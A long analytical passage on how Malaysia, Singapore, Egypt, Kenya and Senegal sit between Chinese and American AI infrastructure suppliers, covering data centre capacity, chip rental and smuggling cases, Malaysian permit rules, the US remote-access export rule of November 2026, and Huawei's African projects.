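# Southeast Asia, Africa and the Global South between Chinese and American AI infrastructure

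## Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore: American chips, Chinese customers

The United States and China compete to supply other countries with the infrastructure needed to build and run AI: chips, data centres, electricity, networks, cloud services and models. Neither leads in every layer. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful chips, although TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend family. Huawei is also the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the biggest cloud services outside China. The strongest models are American, but the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese. Operators from many countries own the data centre buildings, and the host country supplies the land and power.

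Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, argued that China would use the computing power for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS tightened the thresholds to cover those chips and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

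Export controls apply when goods or technology cross a border or change hands, so they did not cover renting. A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia never takes delivery of the chip. It sends in data and gets back results or a trained model. The US government moved to close this gap only in November 2026, with a rule on remote computing described in The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

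Governments that deal with both suppliers often hedge. Kuik (2008), in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers*, compared how Malaysia and Singapore had responded to a rising China and found that neither had fully opposed it or sided with it. Both adopted offsetting policies, some to profit from China while relations were good and others to limit their losses if relations worsened. By this definition, a country that earns money from both powers is hedging only if it also tries to limit its potential losses. In a 2024 article, Kuik added that Malaysia stays neutral overall while aligning with different partners in particular fields.

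That is a reason to examine AI infrastructure one layer at a time and ask the same three questions about each country. Does it buy from both Chinese and American suppliers at the same layer? Could it afford to switch from one to the other? Who decides which customers it may serve, its own government or a foreign one that issues the licences?

### Why the boom went to Johor

Singapore was Southeast Asia's data centre hub long before the AI boom, but it ran short of space. It imports water and power, and data centres were using 7% of its electricity when the government paused new construction in 2019 (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*). The pause ended in January 2022. By the time ChatGPT came out that November, developers had already started to look across the strait to Johor, Malaysia's southernmost state.

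Video streaming and stock trading are sensitive to delay, so their servers have to sit near users. Training a language model is less tied to location because it processes a fixed body of data and nobody is waiting for a reply, so it can run wherever land and power are cheap. Johor suited both kinds of work, since Singapore's undersea cables are next door. The *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, lists further attractions: the lowest electricity tariffs among the region's five large economies, generous tax allowances, and a reputation for neutrality that drew investors from both the United States and China. In The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions*, Alex Liew, who chairs a Malaysian technology trade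 association, put the cost of running a data centre at 30% below Singapore's.

Singapore has since slowly reopened to new data centres. Its digital ministry told parliament in March that it had no fixed ceiling in mind but would allocate new capacity mainly through competitive calls (MDDI, 2026). The second call offered 200 megawatts (MW) and closed at the end of that month, The Nation Thailand reported. Some individual campuses in Johor have more capacity than that.

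The size of Malaysia's data-centre boom depends on what is counted. Live capacity means centres that can run today, while a pipeline also includes building sites and planned projects. The August 2026 figures below come from the property consultancy Knight Frank, as reported in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). For Singapore, MDDI (2026) gave a higher official figure in February, which covers companies' own data centres as well as cloud and rented ones. The largest figure came from Malaysia's trade minister, quoted in Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

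| Status | Place and date | Megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Johor, 2024 | 397 | AMRO |
| Live | Malaysia, end of 2025 | 860–1,000 | AMRO |
| Live | Johor, August 2026 | 1,110 | TechRepublic |
| Live | Singapore, August 2026 | 1,118 | TechRepublic |
| Total capacity | Singapore, February 2026 | over 1,400 | MDDI |
| Pipeline | Johor, August 2026 | 8,542 | TechRepublic |
| Forecast | Malaysia, 2029 | 3,000–4,000 | AMRO |
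| Maximum demand of 117 centres | Malaysia, November 2026 | about 23,500 | Mustaffa |

By Knight Frank's count, Johor has caught up with Singapore in about five years. The 23,500 MW is close to the entire generating capacity of Peninsular Malaysia, which AMRO puts at 27,000 MW, but operators have reasons to reserve more power than they need. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that some may have signed early for large amounts of power to lock in the price, with half of it set aside for Chinese clients. According to TechRepublic, 38 projects held supply agreements for 5,900 MW at the end of 2024 and were drawing 405 MW.

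Investment follows the same pattern. Between 2025 and 1 November 2026 Malaysia approved 60 data centre projects on the peninsula, worth RM368 billion. Four were operating by that date, 13 were under construction and 43 were still planned, according to a trade ministry reply to parliament reported in Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. The national investment agency, which keeps a separate series, approved RM95.8 billion for data centres and cloud computing in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of all its approvals (Business Today's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026)). Mustaffa's figure for the first nine months is RM123.5 billion, which leaves only about RM28 billion for the third quarter. Approvals are uneven, so one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but the slowdown came before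 the American rule.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

In an AI data centre, one company may own the building, with its power connection and cooling, while another owns the chips. A cloud operator rents out the computing time, and a final customer uses it to train or run models. Google can fill the first three of these roles itself. In Johor different companies often fill them, and the American rules encourage this because a Chinese company that needs a licence to take delivery of a chip can still rent computing time from a company that doesn't need one.

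ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of the Chinese customers in Malaysia. According to McKinsey's *Colos*, Bridge Data Centres, an operator backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, used modules prefabricated in China to deliver the first phase of a Johor data centre for ByteDance in under a year. Separately, Thambiratnam and Gill report in a Malaysian business magazine that ByteDance joined with Aolani Cloud to deploy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia at a cost of US$2.5 billion. Their account is second-hand, so the figures deserve some caution. The B200 could not legally be sold to China, but ByteDance could legally use it in Malaysia.

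This is also why statistics on investors' nationality are less informative than they seem. The Star's *Malaysia secures RM54.13bil approved digital investments in 3Q25* (2025) reported that Malaysia approved RM54.1 billion of digital investment in the third quarter of 2025, including RM25.1 billion from Singapore-based investors, RM17.2 billion from Malaysians, RM6.4 billion from Americans and RM3.0 billion from Chinese investors. China's share of that total was small, but in the first nine months of 2026 it was the second-largest foreign investor in Malaysia, level with Singapore at around RM38 billion and behind the United States at about RM60 billion. Mustaffa's figures for those nine months, however, cover every industry, not data centres alone. The label "Singapore-based" also shows only where investors are located, not where their money or customers come from.

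Estimates of who uses the capacity differ widely. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes 70% of demand from hyperscalers (the giant cloud and platform companies) in the Asia–Pacific region to Western firms and 30% to Chinese ones. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, argues that such counts understate the Chinese share in Malaysia because they omit colocation, where tenants install their own servers in an operator's building. Chai finds that Chinese workloads may rival or exceed American ones when colocation is included. The claim is carefully worded and based on corporate filings. Chai's estimate seems more accurate for Malaysia than a regional average of hyperscalers, because colocation is the fast-growing part of the market and, as McKinsey notes, ByteDance is an anchor tenant in many such buildings.

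Much remains unknown even about the largest well-documented site, a campus at Nusajaya in Johor run by the Singapore-headquartered operator DayOne. DayOne began as the overseas arm of GDS, one of China's biggest data centre companies, which reduced its stake in stages and spun the business off in January 2025 (The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025)). Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of large AI data centres, puts the campus at 473 MW, with computing power equal to about 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI used satellite and drone images and company statements to trace the campus's growth from 50 MW at the end of 2024 to 240 MW in January 2026 and the full 473 MW by October. The full figure equals about 43% of the live capacity that Knight Frank counted in all of Johor in August, though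 the last four buildings may have opened after that count.

No outsider has counted the chips, so the chip total is less certain than the power figure. Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment, then converts it to a chip count by assuming each building uses the kinds of chip on the market when it opened, in this case H100s first and the newer B300s later. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings is 34,000 H100-equivalents for 50 MW. At that ratio the whole campus would hold about 320,000, a little over half the published figure.

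Epoch AI lists the chip owner as unknown, but there is one clue in the finances. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the campus, chips included, at US$17.9 billion, whereas DayOne has raised RM30 billion, or roughly US$7.3 billion, in bank financing for all of Johor, after a consortium of seven banks doubled it in October (Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). One would expect a gap of that size if DayOne pays for the buildings and its tenants pay for the servers, but it isn't proof, since DayOne has other sources of capital. A regulator relying on public information can identify the building's owner, but not which company controls half a million chips' worth of computing power, or for whom.

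### What Malaysia gains and what it pays

According to AMRO's study, only about 30% of the value added from capital spending stays in the country during construction, because operators import nearly all the equipment. Most of that share goes to builders and the makers of cement, steel and glass. Once a centre is running, about 70% of the value added from its operating expenses is domestic, chiefly from rent and utility bills, but these yearly expenses are small compared with an outlay like Nusajaya's.

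Data centres have contributed to Malaysia's growth but create few jobs for the money invested. The services sector grew 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, and the central bank named data centre demand among the causes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By March 2025 the government had approved RM144.4 billion of data centre investment from which it expected 1,429 jobs (Bernama's *Data Centre Investment Surges To RM144.4 Bln By March 2025*), or about RM100 million per job. AMRO estimates that most centres keep 30 to 50 permanent staff. The trade ministry's newer rule of thumb is one or two jobs per megawatt, so a 200 MW campus would employ 200 to 400 people after a construction phase with up to 2,400 workers on site. Both estimates can be right because most Malaysian data centres are small.

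Tax is the most contentious issue. A new company can choose between an allowance of 60% or 100% of its capital spending and a special income tax rate of 10% or 15%, depending on the conditions it meets. The government has been disappointed by the receipts, and in a speech to the industry published by the trade ministry, MITI, the minister relayed the complaint that data centres bring in too little revenue, directly or indirectly.

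Malaysia's data centres need large amounts of power and water. By December 2024 they had applied for more than 11,000 MW, equal to around 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of data centre capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day. Sources disagree on whether Malaysia is short of water. Chandler calls it one of the most water-stressed countries in the world, while AMRO ranks it among the least stressed in its region. In Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, Lee Ting Han, the Johor official responsible for data centres, says the state has enough water but not enough treatment works and pipes, which is probably the best answer. The first phase of three new supply facilities is due in June 2027.

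Johor residents held Malaysia's first protests against a data centre complex in February 2026, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reported. By then, the state had banned the two categories of data centre that use the most water. It had also rejected about 30% of applications in the second half of 2024, largely because applicants could not show that they would use resources sustainably. From February, the federal government also restricted new centres that do not serve AI, AMRO (2026) noted in a July article. Zaikariah (2026), writing for the Malaysian think tank ISIS, asks why centres that serve overseas markets should have a claim on local water and electricity.

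That restriction also reduces Malaysia's freedom of choice, because it shifts the remaining growth towards AI, the business that depends most on American chips. Domestic customers could not fill the gap if the foreign ones left. Joe Gao, an investor in Chinese AI companies, told the South China Morning Post (republished by The Star) that demand in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam was still too limited for so much high-end computing, which made Chinese enterprises crucial customers. A Taiwanese supercomputer builder similarly told Nikkei Asia that Malaysia had plenty of land and cheap power but little local demand for AI chips.

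### Two choices of supplier

Malaysia sells data-centre space and electricity to both the Chinese and American sides but buys its chips from the American side. Nusajaya runs on Nvidia chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and so does the AI centre that the Malaysian conglomerate YTL is building nearby. For a day in May 2025, it looked as if this would change.

On 19 May Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to deploy Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026, alongside a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited the news as a sign that a complete Chinese package of chips and models had arrived on the market. By the next day Teo's office had told Bloomberg it was retracting the remarks about Huawei, without giving a reason. Huawei said it had sold no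 Ascend chips in Malaysia and the government had bought none. The trade ministry then said the project was a private venture by a local company, Skyvast, and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it.

The timing suggests American pressure, though no report at the time established that American officials had asked for the retraction. Six days before the speech, BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls, and Malaysia was in the middle of tariff talks with Washington. The ministry's version is also possible, since a deputy minister may have given a private product launch more official weight than it had. Either way, the government declined to be seen buying Chinese AI chips. Lee told Nikkei Asia later that year that access to Nvidia's chips would have a profound effect on whether the AI data centre trend in Malaysia could last, which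 helps explain why the government would not risk that access for a few thousand Huawei servers.

Singapore turned to a Chinese model for its national AI programme and kept to that choice. The programme, AI Singapore, develops a family of open models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, which American models had tended to handle poorly. It no longer trains them from scratch, but takes an existing open-weight model and continues training it on regional text. Earlier versions started from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 AI Singapore and Alibaba released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 119 languages and dialects, and AI Singapore added more than 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Southeast Asian material.

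Some press coverage was only half right in presenting this as Singapore dropping Meta for Alibaba, because AI Singapore had released a Gemma-based model of the same generation in August and continued to offer it. It therefore had both an American and a Chinese base model, and could switch between them with another round of training and no government licence. In 2008 Kuik had found Singapore warier of China than Malaysia was, and unwilling to show Beijing the same deference, yet Singapore put a Chinese product at the centre of a national AI project. The type of product mostly explains this. A data centre needs new chips every few years and a supplier willing to ship them, whereas AI Singapore already has its copy of Qwen and can keep running it on Nvidia hardware even if Alibaba never releases another version.

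## Chip smuggling, Malaysia's 2025 permit rule and the US controls of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Johor, but sending the chips on to China required an American licence. US officials came to suspect that some chips sold to Southeast Asia were being sent to China without one, and two investigations in Singapore made that suspicion public.

In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. Prosecutors later put the transactions at about US$390 million. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and probably contained Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, said the machines had gone from Singapore to Malaysia but that he did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the charges concern the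 alleged lies to suppliers, and a conviction would not establish that any chip reached China.

The other investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Singapore's police and customs began looking into several companies in February 2025, and asked whether Megaspeed and Alice Huang, a former executive, had made false declarations when buying servers. That June, BIS officers inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed with Singapore's help. The police found too little evidence of offences relating to the company, but they found that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information. She received a stern warning and was banned from re-entering Singapore.

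Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the Megaspeed investigation was continuing (Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*. If the chips stayed in Johor, Alibaba was renting them, which US controls then allowed. The Malaysian government has neither confirmed nor ruled out the separate accusation of smuggling. The trade minister said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company, while the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out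 of Malaysia (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

### What Malaysia's permit rule requires

Malaysia had already responded to smuggling allegations on 14 July 2025 with a directive under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Act controls goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, mostly by requiring a permit to export items on a list. For AI chips, the government used section 12, a catch-all provision for unlisted items.

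According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's commentary, exporters must notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that advanced AI chips may be used for a "restricted activity". This means an activity that supports the making, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or a transaction with someone engaged in such work. The notification rule also covers transhipment and transit. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment may proceed, and if so the exporter must get a permit. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

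On the same day, the trade ministry described a much broader rule. All exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips would need a Strategic Trade Permit, according to its statement, reported in The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*. The two versions differ on what is probably the most common case, an export with nothing to suggest a link to weapons. If a trader in Johor wants to send a rack of Nvidia servers to a Chinese online retailer, the trader needs a permit by the ministry's account but does not have to give notice on Rahmat Lim's plain reading of the directive. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, read the text the same way and left open how the ministry would treat sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

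Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization a year later does not settle the matter. The WTO (2026) lists the measure as non-automatic export licensing for advanced AI chips, meaning that approval is at officials' discretion, which seems to match the ministry's version. But the entry still classes the chips as unlisted goods, which it defines as items that may be used in a restricted activity, so the definition reintroduces the weapons condition. The classification also suggests that the ministry's review of whether to put AI chips on the main list, announced in July 2025, had not led to a listing by July 2026. Listing them would have made the permit compulsory regardless of what the exporter knew.

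The rule has more force than its trigger suggests because applicants must attach a re-export licence from the country of origin, as Baker McKenzie notes. For an Nvidia chip, that country is the United States, so Malaysia's approval depends on an earlier American one. This helps against careless exporters, but a smuggler is unlikely to apply for a permit.

The directive's larger omission is that it does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia, even if engineers in Beijing use a chip in Johor to train their models. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users, Teoh reports. The government could therefore respond to American complaints about smuggling without restricting the rental business, which uses about half of the country's 1,400 MW of data centre capacity to serve Chinese demand, according to industry estimates quoted in the same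 article.

There is little evidence of enforcement. On 13 November 2026, sixteen months after the directive, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had since left, and if so whether they had left lawfully. If exporters had applied for permits in every case, as the ministry's original statement required, the ministry would already have had records of the lawful shipments.

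Malaysia made a wider promise in October 2025, when it signed a trade agreement with the United States that committed it to cooperate on export controls and stop Malaysian companies from undermining American controls. The agreement would enter into force only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. Washington did not need the agreement to control the chips, however, because American export law also covers many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. BIS can require a licence when a Singaporean company transfers a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip to a Malaysian company, even if no American party is involved.

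### The American rules of May and November 2026

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still needed a licence to receive advanced chips. This included a Malaysian subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent. Exporters had asked whether the requirement had lapsed, because the Biden administration's January 2025 rule had moved it to another part of the regulations and the Trump administration had then dropped that rule. BIS added that, "until further notice", bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

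The guidance did not restrict renting computing power. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position without reversing it. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule therefore controls the chips, although some coverage, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes it as treating remote access itself as an export.

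That control applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. It also covers changes of use, so an operator that imported chips for Malaysian customers may need a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese one. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by serving a customer from several buildings, because linked data centres count as one.

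The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS judged that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The table shows the effect on new chips for Malaysia.

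| Situation in Malaysia | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned company takes delivery | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian or Singaporean operator takes delivery | No licence | Licence |
| American operator takes delivery | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Operator provides significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies | No licence for the renting | Licence for the chips above the threshold |

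The rule's worldwide control on Chinese customers applies to every operator, but its country requirement favours American ones. YTL now needs American permission to receive chips in its own country, while Microsoft does not. This may prove the most awkward part of the rule for a government that advertised its neutrality to Chinese and American investors.

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). Regulators calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold.

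The threshold of 760 H100s is very low, equivalent to about 1.1 MW at the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimated for the first Nusajaya buildings. The whole Nusajaya campus has an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, close to 770 times the threshold. Even the lower estimate of about 320,000 is some 420 times the threshold. The 36,000 B200 chips that ByteDance reportedly arranged to use in Malaysia would exceed it more than a hundredfold, since a B200 has over twice the TPP of an H100. By comparison, Nvidia's own limit, as Teoh describes it, was that Chinese business should not exceed 49% of the services its cloud partners offered.

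A customer with 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about twelve days. That much computing power is useful for research or for running a modest commercial service, but it is nowhere near enough to train a leading model in 2026. Almost any serious Chinese AI project in Johor will therefore need licensed chips.

The rule makes one large exception, for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. This matters in Malaysia, where ByteDance is an important tenant and TikTok depends on such a system. Mustaffa also heard from industry sources that data centres serving social media and e-commerce might avoid the worst effects. But it will be hard to separate the exempt work from the rest, because the same chips can do both.

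Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which by AIAIAI.FYI's count ends on 17 February 2027. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. This threatens their next delivery of chips, a serious risk for a business that must keep replacing its hardware. The rule also makes assertions about the legality of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable, but they leave operators who relied on the old advice unsure whether their past business was legal.

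### Malaysia, Singapore and the banks respond

On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending them controlled goods without a licence. BIS cited a significant risk that they would be involved in diverting chips, a lower standard than proof that they had done so. The list placed three of the seven under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that only two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were in the country, and Tan identifies the third, PT Megaspeed International, as an Indonesian subsidiary.

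Malaysia acted on the list at once. The ministry had its investment agency advise every data centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This advice goes further than the list, which restricts the supply of controlled goods but not the leasing of buildings. Malaysia had reason to be seen to cooperate because, according to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licensing under the November rule.

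Singapore has been more careful to keep the two legal systems separate. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that the country did not enforce other countries' export controls, but he promised firm action against businesses that used Singapore to evade them and offered to help American officials carry out checks. He expected to manage the loss of transhipment trade. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue in the 2025 figures quoted by Tham, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. The 22% mostly reflects where customers place their orders rather than smuggling, since most of the chips never pass through Singapore.

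Wong was more concerned about chips for use in Singapore itself. On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued "trusted access". Their ministries praised the two countries' record of cooperation. Five days earlier, according to Teoh, Singapore had complained that the Americans gave it limited information or assistance during its 2025 investigation. Singapore had an interest in making both points because its bargaining position depends on being the country that carries out checks.

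Lenders had pulled back before the rule appeared. Bankers told Teoh by 13 November that about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power had lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. After the rule, the former project manager who had described operators reserving power for Chinese clients told Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never materialise. This is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the estimate that Chinese customers take about half of Malaysia's capacity.

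### Is the rule worth its cost?

The argument for controlling remote access is that a model trained in Johor is just as useful in Beijing as one trained locally, so a control that blocks chip shipments but allows remote use of the chips is only partly effective. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the restrictions on physical shipment.

The case for the country requirement depends on how much smuggling there is. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would exceed Johor's live capacity in August. The total comes from proprietary data, but the paper also cites public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China.

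That ratio is weak evidence of smuggling. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a legal server that travels through Malaysia widens the gap, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of US$350,000 to US$450,000, which is far too high for a shipment of ordinary machines and hard to explain without a substantial number of AI servers. Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

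But Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States, and they point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. If they are right on both counts, the rule puts a heavy burden on five countries while leaving a larger source of re-exported chips and a similar loophole in the United States. A few days before the rule came out, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) supported some restrictions on China in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, but warned that badly designed ones would hurt American interests.

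The rule has also disrupted legitimate businesses. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts US$12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of this business may return once BIS starts granting licences. Until then, a Malaysian operator has to wait even if it has no Chinese tenants, unlike an American competitor next door.

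Critics have long argued that export controls create customers for Chinese chips, and the November rule gives Chinese companies a new reason to bring their own hardware to Johor. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and keep running finished models overseas, but running them also counts towards the threshold unless it is for recommendations. Huawei's Ascend chips would be the obvious substitute, but Malaysia's retreat from its Ascend announcement in May 2025 suggests that it would hesitate to accept them. For now, the rule has probably increased demand for Chinese chips in Malaysia more than willingness to install them.

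## Huawei and its American competitors in Africa

In Africa, China and the United States are competing over a much smaller market. The continent has nearly 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data centre capacity, according to World Bank figures quoted in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). The Africa Data Centres Association counts 360 MW of active capacity, less than the Nusajaya campus in Johor alone, and considers only about 5% of the continent's data centres ready for AI. Most of what the two countries sell in Africa is therefore more basic: mobile networks, cables, government data centres and ordinary cloud services. Huawei has about 52% of the African market for 5G infrastructure, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate quoted in *Trump administration to lend $100 million to Africell, countering Huawei in Africa*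 (The Straits Times, 2026).

### How a Digital Silk Road project works

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It includes telecoms networks, data centres, smart-city systems and satellite navigation. Beijing publishes no full list of projects, so any count depends on whether the researcher includes Huawei's ordinary commercial sales. Research by the Carnegie Endowment found that North African governments see the Digital Silk Road as a way to narrow the digital divide and create skilled jobs for unemployed graduates.

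A typical project starts when a ministry and a Chinese contractor, often Huawei or its smaller rival ZTE, agree on what to build. The government then applies for a loan from the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China. The bank requires a Chinese contractor and usually expects at least half of the purchases to come from China. Its concessional loans have typically carried about 2% interest over 20 years, with no principal due for the first five to seven. The contractor builds the system, trains local staff and later sells maintenance and spare parts. A government with little cash gets a working system within a few years, but taxpayers owe the money even if no one uses the system.

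Senegal built its national data centre at Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. A Chinese loan paid for the centre, which cost about 46 billion CFA francs (€70 million). Huawei supplied the equipment and technical support, and a Senegalese state agency runs the centre. When President Macky Sall opened it in June 2021, he told the government to move its data and platforms there from foreign servers, citing digital sovereignty. It is unclear how far ministries have done so. The government that took over in 2024 made digital sovereignty a goal of its own technology plan, which suggests the work was unfinished.

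For Sall, sovereignty depended on where data was stored and who ran the data center. American officials usually use the term differently. In 2022 Wendy Sherman, then deputy secretary of state, said countries that chose Huawei were potentially giving up their sovereignty by handing their data to another country.

Kenya followed the same pattern at Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. In 2019 it signed a deal with Huawei worth about US$172 million for a data centre and smart-city systems, supported by Chinese concessional finance. Researchers at Boston University found that Chinese lending to African governments and state companies fell from nearly US$29 billion in 2016 to about US$2 billion in 2024.

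### What Huawei runs and what it sells

One of Huawei's two cloud businesses in Africa is its public cloud, in which it rents out servers that it owns. It opened a public cloud site in Johannesburg in 2019 and another in Cairo in 2024. According to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Brings AI to Egypt*, the Cairo site offers services to Egypt and 28 African countries. That figure refers to countries where customers may be, not to data centres.

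The other business sells equipment and cloud software to governments and telecoms operators for their own data centres, as at Diamniadio. In 2021, Hillman and McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found 70 such deals with governments and state companies in 41 countries worldwide, a count that includes e-government services as well as data centres.

American companies have concentrated on South Africa. Microsoft opened cloud sites there in 2019, Amazon in 2020 and Google in 2024. A South African company can therefore choose among Huawei and three American providers without sending its data abroad. Senegal did not have these options when it borrowed for Diamniadio.

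### Egypt's AI data centre tender

Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad when Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that it had bid for an Egyptian government tender. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a sale would be the first confirmed export of the chips. Huawei offered 1,408 chips from its new 950 series for a cloud where the government could train models. Another 600 chips, from either the same series or the older 910B, would go into two clusters for running trained models (inference). Huawei planned to build everything in 12 months.

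The order is small. Huawei rates a 950 at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half the speed of an H100. Even if all 2,008 chips were 950s, they would equal only about 1,000 H100s. That is enough to run models for ministries and adapt existing ones to Egyptian needs, but far too little to train a leading model. The sale would matter to Huawei mainly as proof that it has foreign customers and can make enough chips to supply them.

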